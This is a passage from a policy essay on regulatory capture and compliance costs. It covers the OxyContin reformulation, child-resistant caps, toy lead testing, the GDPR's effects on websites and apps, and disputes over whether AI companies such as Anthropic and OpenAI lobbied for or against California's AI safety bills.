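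Neither team found that the redesign reduced total overdose deaths, although Alpert and colleagues' estimates of this were too noisy to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Misuse could fall so far without saving lives because heroin kills a larger share of its users. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 per cent of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5 per cent of heroin users. If 10,000 people stopped misusing painkillers, about 15 fewer would die each year, but if 3,000 of them took up heroin, about 15 a year would die from that instead. In a small survey of OxyContin users in treatment, which Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced the drug with something else, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin. People in treatment are probably more dependent than most, so the share of all misusers who switched to heroin may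 have been much lower.

### Generic oxycodone, Opana and fentanyl

Zhang and Guth think both teams blamed the wrong drug. In newly released sales records, OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20 per cent after adjusting for strength. The rest were mostly generics that people could still crush. Using data on 379 metropolitan areas, they estimate that in places with a lot of OxyContin misuse, other oxycodone pills replaced 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose most where generic oxycodone had been common, and OxyContin made no difference once Zhang and Guth accounted for this. When they left out generics, they got the same result as the earlier studies.

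This is a serious objection, because places with a lot of one kind of oxycodone tended to have a lot of the other. But the survey had no question about misuse of generic oxycodone. Zhang and Guth instead used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, reasoning that users call many oxycodone pills "Percs". This is a plausible but rough substitute. Generic oxycodone had also been spreading for years, so it doesn't explain why heroin deaths turned upward in September 2010. They suggest that the supply of heroin grew, which may be part of the answer.

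Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, accept that people moved from OxyContin to heroin but find that some used another prescription opioid, Opana ER, in between. Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin was reformulated, offsetting about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin use. When Endo reformulated Opana too, heroin deaths rose again in the states where Opana had become popular. Graham and colleagues estimate that heroin deaths might have grown by as much as a third less between 2009 and 2016 if people had not switched to Opana first. Redesigning one product at a time seems to have let people become dependent on a second dangerous prescription drug before it was reformulated too.

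The new tablet might lead fewer people to start misusing opioids, which could eventually reduce deaths, but Evans and colleagues put the likely long-run benefit at only about 120 fewer deaths a year. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states until 2017. They found that states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had faster growth in overdose deaths overall, and in those involving fentanyl (a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin) and cocaine. They argue that the switch to heroin enlarged the illegal market, which then moved on to fentanyl. This could be right, but over a longer period, more other things can differ between states, including how early fentanyl reached them.

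The number of heroin deaths the redesign caused is therefore still uncertain. The evidence that it saved lives overall is weak in every study, including Zhang and Guth's, which found no effect on opioid or heroin deaths. The redesign may have saved lives in some states, since Evans and colleagues found that combined deaths from opioids and heroin grew more slowly after 2010 in states with high oxycodone use but little heroin.

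In its 2013 notice, the FDA compared the old OxyContin with the new one but did not discuss whether people had switched to heroin, although researchers had reported signs of this the year before. A fuller comparison might not have changed the decision. People already using heroin would not necessarily have gone back to a cheap generic OxyContin, and easily crushed high-dose tablets could have attracted new users. But a fuller comparison would have given the government a reason to expand treatment with methadone and buprenorphine, safer opioids that reduce the craving for heroin, before the old tablets disappeared. A regulator that counts only injuries from the redesigned product will miss the harm to people who switch to something worse, and will mistake their switching for an improvement in safety.

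### A test that any cap can pass

In 1970 Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act, which let regulators require packaging that young children would find hard to open. The requirement reached aspirin in 1972 and most oral prescription drugs in 1974. The Act forbids the regulator, now the CPSC, to prescribe a specific design. What the CPSC sets instead is a test:

1. Children aged 42 to 51 months, in pairs, get five minutes to open the package.
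2. The tester silently shows them how it opens and tells them they may use their teeth. They then get another five minutes.
3. A hundred adults aged 50 to 70 get five minutes to open the package, and then one minute to open and close it again.

With a full panel of 200 children, at least 85 per cent must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80 per cent must still not have opened it by the end of the test. At least 90 per cent of the adults must succeed.

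Manufacturers found many ways to pass the child-resistance test. Some caps have to be pushed down while turning, some have to be squeezed at the sides, and some come off only when two arrows line up. Blister packs have no cap. Inventors patented many of these designs, but a drug company that disliked one supplier's price could buy a different kind of closure, usually for pennies. The proposed table saw rule was also based on a test, but most toolmakers would have had no such choice, because a test allows competition only when rival designs exist.

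### The lulling effect

The economist Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the caps had not made children safer. Aspirin poisonings among young children had been falling, but he found no sign that the caps had made them fall faster. Safety-capped bottles accounted for 40 per cent of aspirin poisonings in 1972 and 73 per cent in 1978, although these bottles made up only a little over half of sales. Almost half of the poisonings in 1978 came from bottles left open.

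Viscusi's two explanations were that some adults found the caps such a nuisance that they left them off, and that others thought the bottles were "childproof" and stopped hiding them. Parents who grew careless with aspirin might also grow careless with medicines that had no safety caps. Poisonings from other painkillers, most of which were not required to have the caps until 1980, rose from 1.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 children under five between 1971 and 1980. He attributed roughly half of the increase, about 3,500 poisonings a year, to this spillover.

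Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996). He compared the death rate from oral prescription drugs among children under five with the rate he would have expected without the caps, allowing for changes in use of the drugs and the general decline in accidental deaths. The rate was up to 45 per cent lower, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992, an average of 24 a year. Rodgers worked for the agency that enforced the rule, but the effect is large and deaths are hard to miscount.

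The two results are less contradictory than they look, partly because Viscusi mainly counted poisonings, most of which do little lasting harm, while Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that only slows a child down might prevent deaths without much changing the number of poisonings, because the child swallows fewer tablets before somebody notices. They also studied different medicines. Rodgers later studied aspirin itself, and estimated in 2002 that the caps had cut child deaths from it by about a third, or 90 deaths, between 1973 and 1990.

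Viscusi's comparison with sales also has a flaw. The law lets companies sell one size of a nonprescription medicine in an ordinary bottle, for households without young children. If families with toddlers bought the bottles with safety caps and everyone else bought the ordinary ones, most poisonings would involve safety caps even if the caps worked well. The increase in poisonings from other painkillers is harder to dismiss, but many families were switching from aspirin to acetaminophen (paracetamol) in those years, so there was more of it at home for children to swallow.

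Rodgers counted only deaths from medicines that had the caps, so his method would miss any deaths caused by parents' carelessness with other products. The FDA's comparison of the two OxyContin tablets has the same gap. For the caps, though, the wider figures are reassuring. By the CPSC's count, accidental poisoning by medicines and household chemicals killed 216 children under five in 1972 and around 50 a year in the early 1990s. Poison control centres and better treatment account for part of this fall of about three-quarters, but any deaths the caps shifted to other products were too few to prevent it.

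Viscusi's evidence about open bottles was still useful because it pointed to a fault in the test. The original adult panel was aged 18 to 45, so a cap could pass even if someone with arthritis could hardly remove it, and a grandparent who struggled with it might well leave it off. In 1995 the CPSC replaced that panel with adults aged 50 to 70. Manufacturers had to redesign caps that failed, but they could choose how.

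## Toy testing and data protection: rules with high fixed costs

Drug companies can buy child-resistant caps for pennies because the supplier spreads the cost of designing and testing them over many caps. An American toy maker, however, must pay to test each of its own designs. Even though nobody owns a patent on these tests, their cost can keep small firms out of a market. The European Union's data protection law raised a similar worry about websites and apps, although the evidence there is harder to interpret.

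### Lead paint and the 2008 law

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys contaminated with lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Claims Journal (2009) reports that Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price accounted for six of these recalls and more than 2 million toys. Mattel later agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty. Congress responded to the recalls with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It set strict limits on lead and on phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) in products for children aged 12 and under. It also required manufacturers and importers to send samples to an outside laboratory for testing before selling a product.

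The lead limit is a performance standard, and proving that a toy meets it is the expensive part. A workshop that has never used lead paint needs much the same tests as a company that has just recalled a million toys.

CPSC's implementing rule, *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011), required new tests after any material change to a product and, for most small makers, at least once a year. The agency did not compare the rule's costs with its benefits, because the law did not require it to, but it did estimate the effect on small firms. The estimate used a hypothetical toy with one metal part, two plastic parts and four colours of paint, and prices from the low to middle part of the range that laboratories charged.

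| Test | Number | Price each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead in the metal part | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| Lead in the plastic parts | 2 | $6 | $12 |
| Phthalates in the plastic parts | 2 | $225 | $450 |
| Lead in the paints | 4 | $13 | $52 |
| Soluble heavy metals in the paints | 4 | $125 | $500 |
| Mechanical safety and rough use | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| One full round | | | $1,114 |

One round would probably not be enough. When the CPSC looked at its records on children's shoes, it found several cases in which one sample met the lead limit and another sample of the same shoe failed. It therefore assumed four rounds, which cost $4,456. The cost per toy depends almost entirely on how many toys the maker produces:

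| Toys produced | One round | Four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | $5.57 | $22.28 |
| 200,000 | 0.6 cents | 2.2 cents |

The manufacturer of a toy that sells for $7 or $8 in a shop receives about $4 for it. One round of tests would cost more than the manufacturer's total revenue from a run of 200 toys, while four rounds would cost about half of one per cent of the revenue from a run of 200,000.

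The CPSC then calculated the yearly cost, including record-keeping and the toys that the laboratory destroys, for three hypothetical companies that earn $4 a toy.

| | Large firm | Small firm | Very small firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designs | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toys per design | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Revenue | $400 million | $4 million | $40,000 |
| Testing cost, share of revenue | 1.2% | 11.8% | over 100% |

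Profit is typically about 5 per cent of revenue, so the testing would cost roughly a quarter of the large firm's profit and more than twice the small firm's profit. The very small firm would have to close or charge far more for its toys.

The burden of testing depends more on the length of the production run than on the size of the company. The cost would be minor for a small firm with one best-selling toy, but it might lead a large firm to decide against a toy that only a few hundred children need. The CPSC expected the rule to discourage new firms from serving small markets, such as products for children with special needs. It also thought some manufacturers would delay improving a toy because a changed design needs new tests.

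### Mattel's own laboratories

The 2008 law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the CPSC was satisfied that managers could not influence the results. Mattel had pushed hard for this provision, according to Claims Journal, and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008. In 2009 the CPSC voted 3–0 to accept the first such laboratories, seven belonging to Mattel in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California.

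Michael Green, who ran the Center for Environmental Health in California, complained that Mattel was getting favourable treatment despite being at the centre of the problem, while its smaller competitors paid for outside tests. Mattel replied that its laboratories were protected from corporate influence and that having them beside the production lines let it test more than any other toy company. Neither Mattel nor Fisher-Price had recalled another toy over lead by then. Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* reports that the CPSC turned down some of Mattel's laboratories. The CPSC later recognised four more company-owned laboratories, and by then nearly 250 laboratories could do the required tests.

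Mattel asked for the provision, got it and benefited, which partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is less clear that the public lost anything. Mattel's advantage was also smaller than the complaints suggest. At the CPSC's prices, four rounds of testing at an outside laboratory would add about 4.5 cents per toy in a run of 100,000, and Mattel saved less than that because it had to pay for its own laboratories. A workshop making 200 toys would still have paid $22 a toy if Congress had made Mattel use outside laboratories.

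The 2011 rule also let a firm with its own accredited laboratory go three years between outside tests instead of one. The CPSC admitted that this would mainly help larger manufacturers and could make it harder for small ones to compete.

### What Congress relaxed in 2011

Many small manufacturers complained about the cost, and Congress changed the law in August 2011. US Congress' *Public Law 112-28* (2011) made several changes:

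- A company with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue could avoid many of the outside tests on any product of which it made no more than 7,500 a year. It had to register with the CPSC.
- Future reductions in the lead limit would apply only to goods made after the new limit took effect, so shops would not have to discard old stock.
- The lead limits no longer applied to most second-hand products, including those that people donate to charity shops.
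- The CPSC had to look for cheaper ways of testing.

Small makers still had to meet the safety limits, but for many of those limits they could now rely on their own tests or a supplier's written assurance. Congress kept outside testing for some of the more serious dangers, including those from lead paint, small parts, cribs and pacifiers. In a CPSC statement that October, Commissioner Adler noted that Congress had also refused many calls to halt or gut the testing rule. For the very small firm in the CPSC's example, the changes cut the yearly cost from over $46,000 to about $6,200. That was still 15.6 per cent of its revenue, but a firm that earned $50 a toy would pay only 1.9 per cent.

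The CPSC also decided that wood and most textiles did not need lead tests, and it let toy makers rely on tests of components. If a supplier tests a batch of paint, everyone who uses that batch can share the result.

CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107* describes how small firms had coped with the testing rules, based on answers staff gathered in 2020. A maker of wooden toys with about 1,000 designs had expected each cycle of tests to cost $1 million, but shared component tests cut this to about $50,000. It still dropped many low-selling toys, and it now mostly designs new toys as additions to existing ones so that they can share tests. An importer gave up on a handmade German doll that would have cost $2,350 to test. Some makers of custom cribs had left the market.

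This is thin evidence, because only five people or organisations commented, and a company that had closed was unlikely to comment. The staff also found that small businesses were still the vast majority of firms selling toys and children's clothes. That count doesn't show their share of sales, but it weakens the argument that testing requirements let Mattel take over the market.

One trade association told the CPSC that further relief for small firms was "not warranted". Companies that have already paid to comply have a reason to oppose such relief, though the association may simply have thought the rules worked.

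### Websites and their vendors after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU to limit what they collect and to have a legal ground for using it, such as consent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Some compliance costs, such as legal advice, are fixed.

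The law could also favour large firms by influencing their customers' choices. Most websites use outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and many of them receive data about the visitors. Under the GDPR each vendor became a legal risk, which gave websites a reason to keep the large, well-known vendors and drop the others.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tested this on more than 27,000 websites, made up of the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They used software that appeared to be a visitor in France to record which vendors each site contacted, once just before the deadline and 13 times between then and December.

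| Compared with just before the GDPR | One week later | End of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors per site | down 15% | back to the earlier level |
| Market concentration among vendors | up 17% | back to the earlier level |
| Advertising vendors per site | down 24% | down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25% | up 6% |

Three-quarters of the initial drop came within days of the deadline, so the GDPR almost certainly caused it. Google and Facebook gained the most share. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests the cause was the websites' own caution rather than visitors' greater trust in familiar companies. Sites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many, perhaps because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue.

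By these figures, the effect outside advertising lasted about six months. But websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no group of unaffected sites to show how many vendors websites would have added without the GDPR. Some of the recovery was probably growth that would have happened anyway, and the law may still have been holding the number down. Enforcement was also weak, and regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites may have dropped vendors out of fear and taken them back when nothing happened, so strict enforcement might have made the concentration last.

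Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found fewer vendors per site and a more concentrated market. Even websites with audiences outside the EU, which the law did not cover, connected to fewer vendors. Neither team could tell from these connections whether Google or Facebook used its larger share to raise prices. Companies that help websites comply with privacy law also benefited, with use of their services more than doubling in 2018.

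### Did a third of all apps disappear?

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and reduced the number of new ones by 47 per cent.

Janßen and colleagues think the missing new apps were the greater loss, because most of the apps that left had few users. The law seems to have deterred good and bad apps alike, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would deter only the bad ones. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond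 what they pay, by 32 per cent in the long run.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) object in *Response* that Google itself removed many of the apps. Google had announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017, and it was also removing copies of popular apps and other apps of low quality. On 29 March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from its store, and another half a million were gone by the end of April. The number of apps on Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, did not change that spring and then resumed the slow decline that had begun in 2016.

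This is a convincing objection to the claim about a third of all apps. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, only one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR, which also suggests a smaller effect. However, the survey would have missed developers who had given up altogether. The GDPR may explain part of a further fall of 750,000 apps between late May and October 2018, but only Google has the data to show how much.

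The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods contributed to it, but launches on Apple's store had also halved by late 2018. However, the timing doesn't quite fit the GDPR explanation, because launches started to fall after the middle of 2017, while developers' online discussion of the GDPR jumped only in the quarter when it took effect. Some developers must have planned ahead, and one in eleven in the German survey had decided not to launch a finished app. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but by less than half.

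Fewer launches also don't prove entrenchment. Janßen and colleagues found that apps launched after the GDPR had more users on average, which is consistent with higher costs keeping out the smallest apps. They did not show that large developers took users from small ones.

### The value of privacy

Janßen and colleagues make clear that the 32 per cent loss does not include any benefit from better privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend. In the German survey, almost all developers who sold data to other companies said their revenue had fallen. If some of the missing apps could have made money only by selling people's data without proper consent, stopping them was part of the law's purpose. The same goes for the vendors that websites dropped, since each had collected data about visitors.

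Goldberg points out in *Balancing Act* that a fall in a website's recorded traffic may mean that fewer people visited or that more of them refused to let the site record them. Fewer visits are a cost to the business, but more refusals mean that people are getting the privacy the law promised them. Weighing the GDPR's costs against its benefits would require knowing how much people value this privacy, which none of these studies tried to measure.

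### Are small firms hit hardest?

If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, its share of spending would fall as firms grow. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic tested this across the American economy. They used descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate how much of its work is regulatory compliance, and combined the estimates with payroll data from 2002 to 2014. Compliance accounted for between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of the average firm's wage bill, but the share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees before it began to fall.

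The likely reason is that governments exempt small firms from many rules and inspect them less often. A growing firm loses these advantages before it is large enough to spread the cost of compliance over many sales. This fits the toy law, under which a company with $900,000 in revenue can avoid many of the tests, while one with $4 million has to pay for all of them.

The wage data probably understate the burden on the smallest firms, though. If a toy maker pays a laboratory $4,456, that cost does not appear in its payroll, and neither do the evenings its owner spends on paperwork. The data also omit firms that never opened because of compliance costs.

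Newer work on apps suggests that the cost of compliance is not always fixed. Kesler et al. (2025) compared what 852 apps disclosed about sharing users' device IDs for advertising with what the apps actually did. About 40 per cent did not comply, and popular apps were no more likely to comply than others. Popular apps should have found a fixed cost easier to bear, so it was probably not the main obstacle. Much of the cost seems to be lost advertising revenue. Apps that broke the rules earned at least 10 per cent more from advertising than they would have by complying, so the cost of complying grows with an app's revenue. Where regulators rarely check, such a rule favours companies that ignore it, whatever their size.

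Mid-sized firms are the most likely to grow into serious rivals of the market leader. An exemption with a sharp limit protects small firms but can discourage them from growing. The revenue limit for toy makers has risen with inflation to $1,436,864, according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing*. For a company with 50 designs just below the limit, crossing it would add about $200,000 a year in testing costs at the CPSC's 2011 prices, nearly three times a typical profit for a company of that size. Sharing component tests might reduce this to $50,000, which is still most of the profit.

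In 2010, the CPSC had proposed a gentler approach that would have exempted every product from repeat tests until the company had made 10,000 units of it, regardless of the company's size. Each new toy would still have needed a first round of tests, but a growing company would have started paying for repeat tests gradually, as each toy reached 10,000 units. The agency set the proposal aside after Congress passed its own exemption.

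## Whether AI companies have lobbied for strict rules or against them

Congress exempted small toy makers from some tests only after they complained about the cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, proposed an exemption for small developers while California was still writing its AI safety law. Critics still accuse the company of using safety rules to shut out competitors.

An AI company could capture regulation by winning strict rules that its rivals find harder to meet. It could also weaken the rules that apply to itself, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Public debate is mostly about the first kind of capture, but most of the evidence is about the second.

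### The accusation and the replies

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most capable AI models. Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

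In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. All three companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Meta was also a frontier lab, but it released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, rejected the charge. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that even some challengers of the big companies wanted government intervention.

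The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

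A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempts any company with yearly revenue below $500 million. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-up customers, so damaging start-ups would make no sense. This is true of start-ups that buy access to Claude, but others train competing models or run open-weight ones instead, and Anthropic could gain if those start-ups disappeared.

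The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running models takes so much computing, and said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models. In response, Sacks compared an AI regulator to the state offices that license American drivers and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

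Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though food safety rules are easier for big chains to follow. This comparison slightly understates the risk to competition in AI, because very few people can afford to train a leading AI model, while thousands can afford to open a restaurant. A rule that kept out two or three newcomers would therefore matter much more in AI than in the restaurant business.

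Many of the people in this dispute have money at stake. Andreessen and Sacks invest in start-ups, and LeCun's employer gave away models that its rivals charged for. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, belongs to a firm that has invested in Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how an industry can allege regulatory capture just to avoid regulation. All this is a reason to look at what the companies asked for, though it doesn't make either side wrong.

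### What researchers have found

Metcalf (2025) warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, a paper summarised by Longterm Wiki, that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf describes how captured rules could harm small developers and the public, and finds existing proposals for preventing these harms inadequate. Dickinson, citing Metcalf, says AI is vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect attempts at capture, but they apply equally to lobbying for strict rules and against them, so they don't show which has happened.

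For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts who had watched the lobbying. Most interviewees were American, and the researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

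| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering debate toward certain risks, or offering a company's own safety policy as the model for a rule | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials | 13 |
| Academia | Funding research, or supplying the computing it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or publicising only the good ones | 9 |
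| Status | Officials deferring to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media | Shaping press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Backing candidates, or offering them speaking engagements | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not yet made money from their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn's column. The other, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. This still applies to companies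 training a frontier model from scratch, but not to a start-up that cheaply adapts an open-weight model.

Most interviewees also did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. The interviews took place in early 2024, when the United States had little AI policy, and 17 interviews are too few to show how common a practice is. Still, people who worked close to the process were mainly worried that companies would weaken the rules, the opposite of what Andreessen had described.

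In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. About half of the articles contained an argument justifying the companies' behaviour. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

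The counts depend heavily on which articles the team read. Members of the team and other researchers had collected 25 articles because they seemed to involve capture, and lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of these. It appeared in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The coding also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35.

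Birhane and colleagues also use the word "capture" broadly. One of the most common mechanisms they identify is disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. This may be illegal, but it need not involve influencing a regulator. Their list has no separate entry for seeking strict rules that burden rivals, so they were more likely to notice companies resisting regulation. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether any of these tactics changed a rule.

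Another worry is that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments sent to US federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

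Companies do not seem to be giving agencies large amounts of research, at least in public. They may not need to, since they can lobby in private meetings, which leave no such record. Public comments may also have limited effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of an agency's references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### California's two bills

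Companies' responses to the two main California bills are more direct evidence. SB 1047, which the legislature debated in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and legislators adopted several of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this", as Campus Technology reported in *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill.

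Anthropic's response to SB 1047 does not fit well with a plan to shut out competitors. A company with that aim should have welcomed detailed, costly tests, which it could afford more easily than a newcomer, but Amodei objected to them. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he recalled "mixed feelings" about the bill because he thought precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. Anthropic's amendments look more like an attempt to soften a rule it would have had to follow. They would count as corrosive capture only if they made the public worse off. Among people who wanted a law, some thought the bill had become too weak, while others thought the changes were sensible or gave it a better chance of passing.

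SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic endorsed it, and Nolan reports that no other major lab did. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had threatened some of the bill's supporters with legal action.

The exemption for companies below $500 million makes the law a poor way to hold back start-ups. The strategy that Salop and Scheffman describe depends on raising small competitors' costs, so if the law exempts them, the dominant firm pays to comply without gaining an advantage over them. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

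Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large companies from SB 53, because it had published its own safety policy in 2023 and the law required little new of it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. This may have been part of the law's appeal, but the advantage is small because Google, Meta and OpenAI can easily afford to write and publish a protocol.

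An exemption also doesn't protect a start-up whose supplier is covered. A small company that builds on Meta's open-weight models could lose access to them if the law made releasing them too risky for Meta. Many open-source developers opposed SB 1047 for this reason. The objection is much weaker against SB 53, because having to publish a protocol doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

### Asking for weaker rules

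There is more evidence of companies resisting rules that would apply to them. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the computing threshold at which a model counted as advanced. Large American firms lobbied, and so did Mistral, a French start-up that releases open-weight models. Mistral sought an exemption with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

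In March 2025, OpenAI and Google answered a White House request for advice on its AI plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's statement that policy would decide a "global AI competition". OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on such laws, which Anthropic opposed. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1.

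Companies can also use safety work to argue against regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that techniques such as encryption, synthetic data and alignment (training a model to behave as intended) also serve as means of legal influence. Safeguards, even ones that work well, strengthen a company's case that existing laws don't apply to it or that new ones are unnecessary. If Yew and Judge are right, talk of safety is as useful for avoiding rules as for obtaining them, so Sacks can't infer from Anthropic's warnings alone that the company wants to keep competitors out.

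It is difficult to tell how much this lobbying achieved. The Senate vote was a clear defeat for companies that wanted to avoid state laws. President Trump later signed an executive order against those laws, which was closer to what OpenAI had requested, but Sacks and others in the administration had their own reasons for wanting it. Carpenter and Moss's warning against inferring regulatory capture from who gained also applies when companies gain from the absence of a rule.

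### Lobbying and campaign money

According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of those in Washington. Senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $24 million. These totals show how much the companies cared about policy, but lobbying reports list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, not which side it took.

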